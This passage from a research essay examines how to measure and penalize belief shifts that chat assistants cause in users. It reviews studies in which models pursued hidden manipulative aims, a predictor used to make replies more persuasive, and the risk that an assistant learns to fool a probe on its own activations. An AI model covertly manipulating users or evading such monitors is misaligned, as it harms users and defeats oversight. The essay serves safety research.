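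*BeliefShift* (2026) tests how well language models follow a user's changing beliefs over many sessions, and suggests using the test as an extra reward in training. It checks whether the assistant updates its picture of the user when she has really changed her mind, and whether it drifts along with her when there is no evidence for doing so. Both are useful to know, but neither measures the change that the assistant caused in her.

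### Logs from other models

The recommender's user model learned from 7,500 records of slates and choices. Chat companies have far more conversations than that, but ordinary logs don't record what users believed before and after. Many conversations also end after one answer, so there is no later message from which to infer a change of mind. In *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, only about 41% have more than one turn.

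Experiments have started to fill the gap since the forum posts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a model that predicts belief change at each turn from the dialogue so far. They used its predictions to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, which is the opposite of penalizing belief change. The same predictor could in principle supply the S in the objective. Data collected for a shift penalty can therefore also be used to build a better persuader.

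Other datasets are narrower. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to one of four models once a week for four weeks and reported changes of opinion, but on only three topics: climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes on ten British policy questions. Participants earned about £12 an hour and conversations typically took 14 minutes, so pay for the talking time alone came to about £2,800 per thousand conversations. Data on any one question are therefore affordable, and the obstacle is the number of questions. The forum objection no longer holds for prominent political issues, but still holds for most of what people ask assistants about, such as their health, money and quarrels.

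The data must also resemble what the new assistant will write. The recommenders in the simulation chose among six slate distributions at each of ten steps, which allows about 60 million sequences. If a writer has ten plausible options for each word, there are 10^50 possible replies of 50 words. The records also come from few models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the million WildChat conversations all involve GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and date from April 2023 to May 2024.

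Researchers who study learning from fixed records call this the problem of coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a coefficient that is, in essence, the ratio of how often a policy would reach a situation to how often the records contain it. If a new assistant would use a flattering tactic in one conversation in 100 and the records contain it in one in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000. If the records never contain it, the ratio is infinite, and researchers can learn nothing about the tactic from them without further assumptions.

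If we assume that similar texts have similar effects, as seems natural for chat, a predictor can estimate the effect of a reply without having seen its exact words. But small changes in a model can affect how persuasive it is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they treat as equal in scale and different only in their later training. The newer version was about 3 points more persuasive. A predictor fitted to the older version might detect the difference from the text, but if it did not, the error would be about large enough to reverse the choice between replies A and B.

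The KL term offers some protection. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods which learn only from a fixed set of compared replies need records covering all possible replies. Methods that also sample from the model during training, and use those samples to enforce the KL term, need records covering only the replies that models close to the old one would give. The proof concerns learning people's preferences, but its reasoning carries over to predicting shifts. A higher β keeps the assistant close to text for which the predictor has data. However, it also prevents some of the improvement that training was meant to bring, and it doesn't help with a newly built model that nobody has talked to yet.

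The other remedy is to gather more varied data. The forum objection applies fully here, because researchers would have to show people manipulative replies to learn how they respond.

### Beyond the next reply

In the recommender simulation, training ran over ten steps, so it captured how a slate affected the user later on. Developers usually train chat assistants on single replies, as Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) note in *CollabLLM*. Such training leaves out the user's state at the end of the conversation, because the conversation doesn't continue past the reply.

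Wu and colleagues prompt a language model to play the user and continue the conversation with the assistant after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score combines task success, brevity and how engaging the exchange is. A developer could add a penalty for the predicted shift at the end of each conversation.

The extra computation is considerable. Scoring eight candidate replies by three simulated futures of two turns each requires generating 48 more user messages and 48 more assistant replies. Wu and colleagues therefore limit how far ahead they look, having tried one, two and three turns and judged that two gave the best balance between benefit and computation. Suh and colleagues simulate whole conversations of up to five user messages, which is long enough for 91% of those in WildChat. Neither method would detect an influence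 that builds up over weeks of use. Both methods also depend on how realistic the simulated user is, because it determines what happens after each reply.

A predictor that estimates belief change turn by turn, like the one trained on the GPT-4o conversations, would not need to simulate the future. But it would miss replies that make a later argument more persuasive without changing beliefs immediately.

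Longer training also has a drawback, because an assistant rewarded for whole conversations would have the same incentive as the far-sighted recommender to change its users for later gain. A developer might try to avoid this by rewarding each reply only for its immediate quality while penalizing the shift at the end of the conversation. Nobody appears to have tested that combination in a chat assistant. The nearest evidence, from the recommender simulation, is mildly discouraging because the penalized myopic recommender did worse on the combined measure than the penalized far-sighted one.

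## How well do opinions stated before and after a chat measure the change?

Developers could use the ratings that users give before and after a chat to compare how far two versions of an assistant shift users' opinions, or to train the user model for a shift penalty. Errors in the ratings would carry over into the comparison or the penalty.

### What the difference contains

Let t₁ be the opinion a participant really holds before the chat and e₁ the error in her answer, so that her first rating is y₁ = t₁ + e₁. Her second is y₂ = t₂ + e₂. The stated change is then

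y₂ − y₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

Stated opinions contain errors from hasty clicks, misread questions and uncertainty about whether a view is a 60 or a 70. Suppose the errors before and after a chat are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 on a 100-point scale. Their variances add, so the error in the difference has an SD of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, people whose opinions have not changed will still show an average absolute change of 14.1 × √(2/π) = 11.3 points. That is about as far as the most persuasive commercial models moved people in the British experiments on political issues. The stated change after a single conversation is therefore a poor measure of how far that person's opinion moved, although the errors largely cancel when signed changes are averaged over many conversations.

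Political scientists have long disagreed about what causes such errors. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), examined a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them switched sides from one interview to the next, and Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on some issues and made up an answer when asked. Christopher Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), argued instead that most people hold fairly steady opinions, which vague questions measure badly.

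If Achen is right, a developer can recover people's opinions by asking more and better questions. If Converse is right, on many topics people have no opinion until the chat creates one. This is probably true of much of what people ask assistants about, such as which of two unfamiliar products to buy.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides a figure for how much answers vary within one sitting. The study asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group of 164 recorded a short statement of their views without AI. The control group's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.94, and the change between them had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.92, or 9.2 points on a 100-point scale. If nobody in this group changed their mind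 and the errors were independent, each answer had an error SD of 9.2 / √2 = 6.5 points.

The true error may well be larger, because people who answer the same question twice in one sitting can remember what they said. If a single answer has an error SD of σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the difference has an SD of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.58, this SD would also be 9.2. We therefore can't tell from a high retest correlation whether people answered accurately or remembered their first answers.

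Researchers can make it harder for participants to remember their earlier answers by changing the questions. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied whether chats change how people rank values such as achievement and tradition. They split a 57-item questionnaire into three parallel forms of 19 items, so that no participant saw the same item twice. In a trial with 100 people, scores from different forms had an average correlation of 0.79. The forms also differed slightly in difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 6, some scores were up to 0.37 points higher on one form than on another, which is about as large as the effect they later found, so they varied the order of the forms and adjusted for the form in their analysis.

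### Errors that averaging does not remove

Some errors push answers in a particular direction, so collecting more answers doesn't remove them. Regression to the mean is the most predictable of these. Suppose true opinions have an SD of 25 around an average of 50, and answers have an error SD of 10. Real opinions then account for 625 / 725 = 0.862 of the variance in answers. Even if their opinions don't change, people who first answer 90 will give an average second answer of 50 + 0.862 × 40 = 84.5, because some of them reached 90 by error. A user model trained on such data without a control group would predict that any chat makes extreme users more moderate.

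Anchoring can make a change in opinion look smaller than it is. A participant who answered 70 before the chat may stay near 70 afterwards to appear consistent, even if the chat has moved her to 50. Frantzi and colleagues asked only one question about feminism before the conversation to avoid fixing people in their initial position, and surrounded it with two distractors, about social media and climate change. Leaving out the first question would prevent anchoring, but Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking beforehand made the results of survey experiments more precise and changed the estimated effects little.

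Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. In the feminism study, the second question began "Given your conversation/reflection exercise", which comes close to asking people to reconsider. The control group saw the same wording, but only the people who had heard an AI argue for one side could tell which way they were expected to move. The researchers acknowledge that such demand effects are possible. They add that some participants critical of feminism may have felt freer to admit it after the AI had taken that side, which would change their answers without changing their views. To prevent guessing, Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed only at the end that they were studying values.

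The scale also misses some changes at its ends. About 16% of the final answers on feminism were at 0 or 10, and anyone who starts there cannot report becoming more convinced. Some people never give a second answer. The analysis includes 616 of the 870 people who passed the first attention check. The dropout rate did not differ significantly between conditions, but the p-value (0.064) was close to the usual cutoff, and many of those who left had technical trouble before any conversation began.

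Asking users afterwards whether the chat influenced them would be simpler, but their answers may not reflect how much their opinions changed. In the feminism study, people found the conversations about equally persuasive whichever position the AI took, although one position moved opinions about two and a half times as far as the other. In the study of values, ratings of qualities such as the AI's intelligence and trustworthiness did not significantly predict whose values had shifted.

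### How noise distorts a penalty

Ordinary random noise does different damage depending on how the penalty converts a stated change into a cost. For a squared penalty the damage is mild. If δ is the true change and the errors are unrelated to it, the average squared stated change is

E[(y₂ − y₁)²] = E[δ²] + 2σ²

With an error SD of 10, the last term adds 200 to every policy's penalty, so it cancels when training compares two policies. The effect of error doesn't cancel this way with an absolute penalty, or with a threshold that counts only stated changes of more than, say, 20 points. The table shows what each would give for people who all changed by the same amount.

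| True change | Average absolute stated change | Average squared stated change | Share stating a change above 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 200 | 16% |
| 5 | 12.0 | 225 | 18% |
| 10 | 14.0 | 300 | 26% |
| 20 | 21.0 | 600 | 50% |

When the penalty uses the absolute value of a noisy measurement, the first 5 points of real change raise the average measured shift by only 0.7 points. This can change which reply training favours. In the earlier example about a congestion charge, reply A earned a reward of 0.80 and caused an excess shift of 9 points, while reply B earned 0.70 and caused 1 point. At a weight of 0.02 per point, training correctly favoured B. If the developer instead used the absolute value of measurements with a noise SD of 14.1, the average measured shift would be 13.5 points for A and 11.3 for B. A would then score 0.53 and B 0.47, so training would favour A. A developer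 can avoid most of this distortion by averaging many people's answers, or predicting their average, before taking the distance from the baseline.

The squared penalty can also be misleading because the noise may depend on the policy. Suppose one assistant leaves users confused, raising the error SD of their second answers from 10 to 12. The average squared change rises by 144 − 100 = 44, as much as if the assistant had moved everyone by 6.6 points. An assistant that reminded users of their first rating would get a lower penalty, because their second answers would match the first whether or not their views had changed.

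The feminism study shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. The table shows its results converted to a 100-point scale, where negative changes are towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough.

| Condition | Average change | SD of change | Average squared change | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | −2.2 | 9.2 | 89 | 0 |
| AI argues "too far" | +1.8 | 11.4 | 133 | 44 |
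| AI has no assigned stance | −5.4 | 14.9 | 251 | 162 |
| AI argues "not far enough" | −11.3 | 18.4 | 466 | 377 |

For the AI with no assigned stance, the average change of 5.4 points accounts for only 29 (5.4²) of the 251 squared points. The rest is variation between people. This may be because some people moved a long way in opposite directions, which a penalty should count, or because the conversation made their answers less reliable, which a penalty should not count.

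One remedy would be to ask two different questions about the same opinion, each before and after the chat, and multiply the two stated changes instead of squaring one. If the errors on the two questions are independent, they cancel on average and the product averages δ², even when the size of the errors depends on the policy. A participant eager to please would still bias both answers in the same direction.

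### How many conversations a comparison takes

To detect a difference of Δ points between the average shifts of two policies, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / Δ²

conversations per policy. Errors alone give an SD of 14.1, but people also differ in how far they really move. If those differences have an SD of about 17, the total is √(14.1² + 17²) = 22. Detecting a difference of 2 points then takes 15.7 × 484 / 4, or about 1,900 conversations per policy. Detecting 1 point takes four times as many.

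The talking time for 3,800 conversations would cost roughly £10,600 at the rate of pay in the British study of expert persuaders. A company could hardly repeat this for every topic after every round of training, so a penalty would usually have to rely on predicted shifts.

Comparing policies by their average squared change takes even more data. Suppose one policy moves everyone by 5 points, another moves nobody, and the errors are as before. About 125 conversations per policy are enough to detect the difference in average change, but detecting the difference in average squared change takes about 2,300. However, the simple average misses a policy that pushes half its users one way and half the other.

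### What a control group removes

A control group answers the same questions without the treatment, so subtracting its change removes whatever affects both groups equally. In the feminism study, the control group only recorded their own views, yet they moved 2.2 points towards "not far enough". A developer would need 3,800 conversations to detect a difference of that size. The assistant arguing that feminism had gone too far appeared to move people by only 1.8 points, but its estimated effect relative to the control group was 3.8. For the assistant with no assigned stance, the same comparison reduced the effect from 5.4 points to 3.7.

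The change that remains after subtracting the control group's change depends on what the control group did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding control in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided imaginary capital between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements, all on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them, the control group, then turned over cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one version and not to deceive people or invent facts in the other.

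The study counts two kinds of belief change. Participants who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model "flipped" if their rating crossed the midpoint. The others "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could also act on their views by, for example, signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The percentages below are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

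| Outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
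| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both measures of belief count people who cross a threshold, so the effect of noise depends on where a person starts. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, someone whose opinion stays at 55 has about a 31% chance of giving a second answer below 50, and may then count as having flipped. For someone at 80, the chance is about 0.1%. It is easiest to count as having strengthened an opinion near the ends of the scale, where a person at 90 needs to move only 5 points. Some of the changes in every column are therefore probably noise, and the comparison between columns is more reliable than any single percentage.

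The comparison also depends on how persuasive the cards were. In health, the cards alone strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people who could show this change, compared with 17% in finance. The researchers note that the health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. This may partly explain the model's weak results in health, although participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful there. The funds and supplements were invented, so nobody had an opinion about them before the study. The large changes in finance may show how easily a model can sway preferences formed minutes earlier, and be weaker evidence about settled ones.

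Rahman and colleagues used a control even closer to a chat, in which people read a fixed text by an "AI assistant" about the same dilemma that others discussed with a chatbot. This separates the effect of conversation from the effect of reading AI-written considerations, except that the conversations also took about four minutes longer. An assistant's measured shift would therefore differ across these three studies even if its users reacted identically. Which comparison a penalty should use is partly a question of values.

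### How long the changes last

A rating taken right after a chat can't show whether a change of mind will last. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text. The chatbots were instructed to help participants think and never to recommend anything.

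The main score was the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Right after the chats, it had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the reading group, depending on the chatbot. After the third dilemma, later in the same session, the difference was between −0.06 and 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant.

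The effect vanished partly because people returned to their old priorities, but roughly a third of the drop came from the reading group, whose score kept rising. The third dilemma was also about a different subject, which may have brought other values to mind. The shift did not carry over to the next task, but people might still have shown it if they had gone back to the dilemma they had discussed.

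Other effects last much longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, and evidence that longer dialogues durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of political conversations remained a month later. In these cases the AI argued for a particular conclusion, which may have given people reasons they could remember. The thinking partners in the study of values seem only to have made some considerations more prominent for a while.

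A developer might want to penalize lasting changes more heavily, which would require follow-up surveys. But passing changes can also matter if people act on them immediately. For example, if someone accepts a job while a chat has made her career seem unusually important, the decision still affects her after the feeling fades.

Opinions can also change over repeated chats, which is a separate problem for measurement. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. The AI had access to earlier sessions for one group, to answers from a personal questionnaire for another, and to no personal information for the third. In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI and found it more competent and useful over the five days. After the study, they were also more accepting of people sharing intimate information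 with AI.

The study can't show how much of this change the conversations caused, because every group used an AI, or how long the changes lasted, because it ended on the fifth day. It does show that results from a single session can mislead. After the first day, people using either personalized version were less inclined to follow the AI's advice than people using the plain one, but for the version based on the questionnaire, the estimated gap fell by about half over the five days.

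### Whether people act on what they say

In the manipulation experiments, changes in belief were only loosely related to changes in action. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and gained more signatures than the cards did, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. In finance, people who had talked to the model were more likely to invest their bonus but hardly more likely to ask for an adviser. In health, the model told to manipulate flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but neither action changed noticeably. This fits the earlier finding that effects on political attitudes did not match effects on political behaviour.

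Even the link between beliefs and signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. Each participant saw a petition that matched her final stated view, while the study measured whether people signed a petition that matched the model's goal. Changing someone's stated view therefore changed which petition she saw, which alone could increase the number of matching signatures even if nobody became more willing to sign. In finance, people invested in whatever strategy they had settled on, so the conversation may have made them more confident in their plans without moving them toward the model's goal.

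Akbulut and colleagues compare groups, so their results don't show whether the people whose ratings changed were the ones who acted. A developer would need to know this before using stated change as a stand-in for behaviour. Differences between countries are another reason for caution. Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to take the actions on offer in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

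Some behaviour can be measured from the conversation itself, without asking the user. In the five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often participants revealed something personal. The count rose faster among people whose AI remembered earlier sessions, but these people did not rate their own disclosure any higher than other participants did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, researchers could use chat logs to detect some changes in users that a questionnaire would miss.

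## Can a model predict how far a conversation will move a real person?

A shift penalty would usually have to rely on predicted shifts, so its effectiveness depends largely on how well a model can predict them. Prediction is easiest after the conversation has ended, when the model can read everything the person wrote. During training, however, the model would have to score a reply before the person had answered it.

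### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) presents PUPPET, a dataset built to test such predictions. The 1,035 participants, recruited in the United States and Britain, each chose an everyday question about money, health, work, privacy or relationships, such as "Should I start investing?" They first rated a related statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then had 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

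The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions. GPT-4o acted as a harmful, prosocial or neutral assistant, and either drew on a profile of the participant's personality, values and goals or gave generic replies. The harmful and prosocial assistants had a hidden aim and instructions not to reveal it. A harmful aim might be to make a lonely person more dependent on the chatbot, while a prosocial aim might be to encourage healthy ways of coping. At each turn, the program gave the model three manipulative tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and the model could use one or none. The neutral assistant had no hidden aim and gave balanced pros and cons.

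Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, and the changes had an SD of 22.4. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when GPT-4o had a harmful aim. In a smaller study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, the average change was almost the same, at 15.8 points. Every participant talked to an AI, so these figures measure the whole stated change, and the induced shift is only part of it.

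### Manipulative wording and changed minds

If manipulative wording were a good indicator of influence, a developer could penalize the wording instead of predicting the influence. Several research groups have written prompts for using a language model to judge whether a text is manipulative or deceptive. Shen and colleagues ran some of these prompts on all 1,035 transcripts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and compared the scores with the size of each person's change.

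| What the judge rated | Correlation with size of change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Deception, with a prompt from tests of AI agents | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt for courtroom transcripts | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt for film dialogue | −0.022 |

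Only the first correlation differs significantly from zero, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. It comes from the one prompt about how persuasive the conversation was overall, rather than about particular tactics.

The test put the detectors at somewhat of a disadvantage. Some of the prompts came from settings very unlike a chat about savings, and random errors in people's ratings pull every correlation towards zero. Manipulation is also hard for people to judge. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only six.

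Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro suggest the same, though. In conversations about public policy, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it changed beliefs about as often as when it was told not to deceive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other people and sowing doubt were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

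A penalty on manipulative wording would therefore have different effects from a shift penalty. It would lower the reward for a guilt trip that moves nobody, but not for a calm, one-sided selection of facts that moves the reader by 10 points. Training would then favour the one-sided selection over the guilt trip.

That selection is also likely to be the more effective of the two. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective, supplying facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. A developer might still want to penalize manipulative wording, because manipulating people is objectionable even when it fails, but the penalty would not limit how far the assistant moves its users.

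### Predicting the change itself

Shen and colleagues then asked four language models, none trained for the task, to predict each person's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. The table compares their predictions with the actual changes. The root-mean-square error weights large misses more heavily than the mean absolute error does. The last row shows the result of guessing that nobody changed.

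| Predictor | Correlation | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 19.98 | 14.33 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.92 | 16.55 | +2.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.26 | 15.87 | +2.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.29 | 15.64 | −0.13 |
| "No change" for everyone | none | at least 22.4 | 15.7 | not applicable |

The correlations are fairly good, but the errors are large. Guessing "no change" every time would miss by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o misses by 14.3, while Llama and Gemini do slightly worse than that guess. GPT-4o's mean squared error is 399 (19.98²), compared with a variance of 502 (22.4²) in the changes, so its predictions account for about a fifth of the variance, while Llama's account for about 4%.

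Some of the gap between models comes from predictions on the wrong scale. A developer with some human data could correct this by fitting a straight line from predicted to actual changes. The rescaled predictions would explain a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, which is 19% for Llama and 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o already explains nearly that much without rescaling, so the correction would hardly help it.

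GPT-4o's predicted final ratings were slightly too low on average, and Llama's and Gemini's were slightly too high. The researchers describe this as GPT-4o under-predicting change and Llama and Gemini over-predicting it, but the signed errors don't quite show that. If someone's rating falls by 20 points and the model predicts a fall of 10, the error is +10, which counts as over-prediction although the model expected too small a change.

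A bias that is the same for every reply cancels when training compares two replies. Llama's bias was not constant, because Llama overestimated movement mainly when the assistant had a harmful aim. A penalty based on its predictions would probably be too strict in those conversations. The other three models' errors did not differ significantly in size between conditions.

Giving the models each participant's age, income, personality scores, moral values and other details hardly improved their predictions. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that giving persuasive models personal information increased their effect by only 0.43 points on average. A shift penalty might therefore work without personal profiles, which would give users more privacy. However, these profiles mostly described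 broad traits, and what someone already knows about investing may matter more than how outgoing they are.

GPT-4o predicted best when the assistant had both a harmful aim and a profile of the user, with a correlation of 0.54. All four models predicted worst when the assistant had a profile and a prosocial aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that the effects of more obvious persuasion are easier to predict. That would make it easier to penalize harmful influence, but each condition had only about 170 people. The 95% confidence interval around 0.54 runs from about 0.42 to 0.64, which includes GPT-4o's overall correlation.

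The researchers also take the correlations as evidence that the content of a conversation helps predict belief change. It probably does, but the models also saw the first rating, which predicts some of the change by itself because of regression to the mean. If opinions had an SD of 25 and errors an SD of 10, as in the earlier example, and changes varied as much as those in PUPPET, error alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17 between the first rating and the change. A fair test would compare the models with a formula that used only the first rating.

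This advantage also makes it harder to compare the models with the detectors of manipulative wording. The detectors had no first rating, and the researchers compared the detectors' scores mainly with the size of the change, ignoring its direction.

### How much of the error is noise

Even a perfect predictor of people's real opinions would miss the part of the measured change that comes from random rating errors. If PUPPET's ratings were as reliable as the control group's in the feminism study, with an error SD of about 6.5 points, these errors would contribute 2 × 6.5² ≈ 85 of the 502 units of variance, or 17%. With an error SD of 10, they would contribute 200, or 40%.

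A predictor could remove almost none of this noise, so the best possible one would have a root-mean-square error of about 9 to 14 points and explain 60% to 83% of the variance. GPT-4o explains 20%, which is between a quarter and a third of what is achievable under these assumptions.

PUPPET's ratings may be noisier than that. Each person rated a single statement, and some statements were vague, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". If the error SD were 14, noise would make up 392 of the 502 units, and GPT-4o would already be predicting about as well as anyone could. To measure the noise, researchers would need a group that rated the same statements twice without a chat in between.

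A shift penalty requires only an estimate of a reply's average effect on people like the user, not a prediction of each person's rating. Averaging over 1,000 independent conversations would reduce a random error of 20 points to about 0.6, but it wouldn't remove any systematic error. It is therefore more useful to test whether a model can predict which of two assistants moves people further on average, which correlations across individuals don't measure.

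### Newer models

A later study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), suggests that more capable models do not necessarily predict persuasion well. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed their mind. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and the other had not. Eight models read the replies one at a time and judged whether each had persuaded the poster.

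GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, was right about 59% of the time when told to play the poster, and GPT-4o-mini was right about 54% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. The models' scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Averaging several models' predictions would probably not help much, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the human posters.

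The wording of the task changed the direction of the errors. When the models played the poster, some accepted too many arguments and others too few. When they judged as outside observers, all eight missed successful replies more often than they wrongly credited unsuccessful ones. As the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed successful replies in 8% of all its judgments and wrongly credited unsuccessful ones in 38%. When it judged as an observer, those shares were almost exactly reversed. A penalty based on the observer prompt would therefore probably be too weak.

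People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models predicted more persuasion from replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of the posters who received them, but the models predicted only 24% on average, though such replies made up only 1% of the sample. If a penalty underestimated the effect of emotional appeals in this way, training could push an assistant towards using them.

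This is a harder test than PUPPET in some ways. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post, had no access to her reaction to the reply, and had to give a yes-or-no answer. Some replies labelled as failures may have persuaded the poster later in the thread or partly changed her mind. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), a controlled experiment with 391 people, also reports difficulties and bears more directly on whether models can stand in for users.

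### Reading persuasion from inside a model

The predictors described so far write out an answer, which is slow if a developer wants a score after every turn. A linear probe is a cheaper alternative. It is a simple formula applied to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If h is the list of activations at some point in a conversation, the probe estimates

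P(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained such a probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They needed only about 100 persuaded and 100 unpersuaded examples, all written by GPT-4o. They then tested it on other artificial dialogues and on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

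On the artificial dialogues, the probe separated persuaded from unpersuaded listeners perfectly at the second-to-last turn, where they usually announced their decision. In the charity conversations, it did best in the middle, where people typically said whether they would give. It did worse near the end, when people discussed practicalities and said goodbye. In one conversation where the person had refused, a friendly "Have a nice day!" raised the estimated probability of persuasion.

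The probe therefore seems to detect people saying they agree. This is useful for searching logs, but the agreement comes too late to score the reply that persuaded them. The probe also estimates only the probability that someone was persuaded, not how far they moved. The charity test has further weaknesses. Its label was whether the person donated, which some would have done anyway, and GPT-4.1 wrote some of the unpersuaded examples because the original data had too few.

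Using little computation would matter in training, where a developer might score millions of replies. But if the probe used the activations of the assistant being trained, the assistant could learn to keep persuading people while producing activations that make the probe's estimates wrong. Running the probe on a separate, fixed model would avoid that particular problem but require some extra computation.

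### A predictor trained on real changes of opinion

The strongest evidence that prediction can work comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who used it to make models more persuasive. Their predictor, a version of GPT-4o, scored candidate replies without seeing how the person would respond, as a predictor in a shift penalty would have to do. They then tested its choices on new participants by comparing assistants that sent the highest-scored reply with assistants that did not use the predictor.

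Choosing the reply that the predictor scored highest out of 12 at each turn increased the average effect of two open Llama models on opinions by 2.32 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect. The predictor was trained on conversations with GPT-4o, so its success with Llama is some evidence that such a predictor can work on text from a different model.

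The gains were much smaller for commercial models. One study found no improvement, and another, which involved choosing among 20 replies, found a gain of 0.80 points. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points.

A small gain doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor was poor. If the true effects of the available replies have an SD of s, and the predictor's scores have a correlation of ρ with them, then choosing the best-scored of n replies gains roughly

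ρ × s × m_n

where m_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. Treating each conversation as a single choice, ρ × s was about 1.4 points for the Llama models and 0.4 for the commercial models in the second study. Either the predictor was less accurate for the commercial models or their replies differed less from one another. The researchers suspect the latter.

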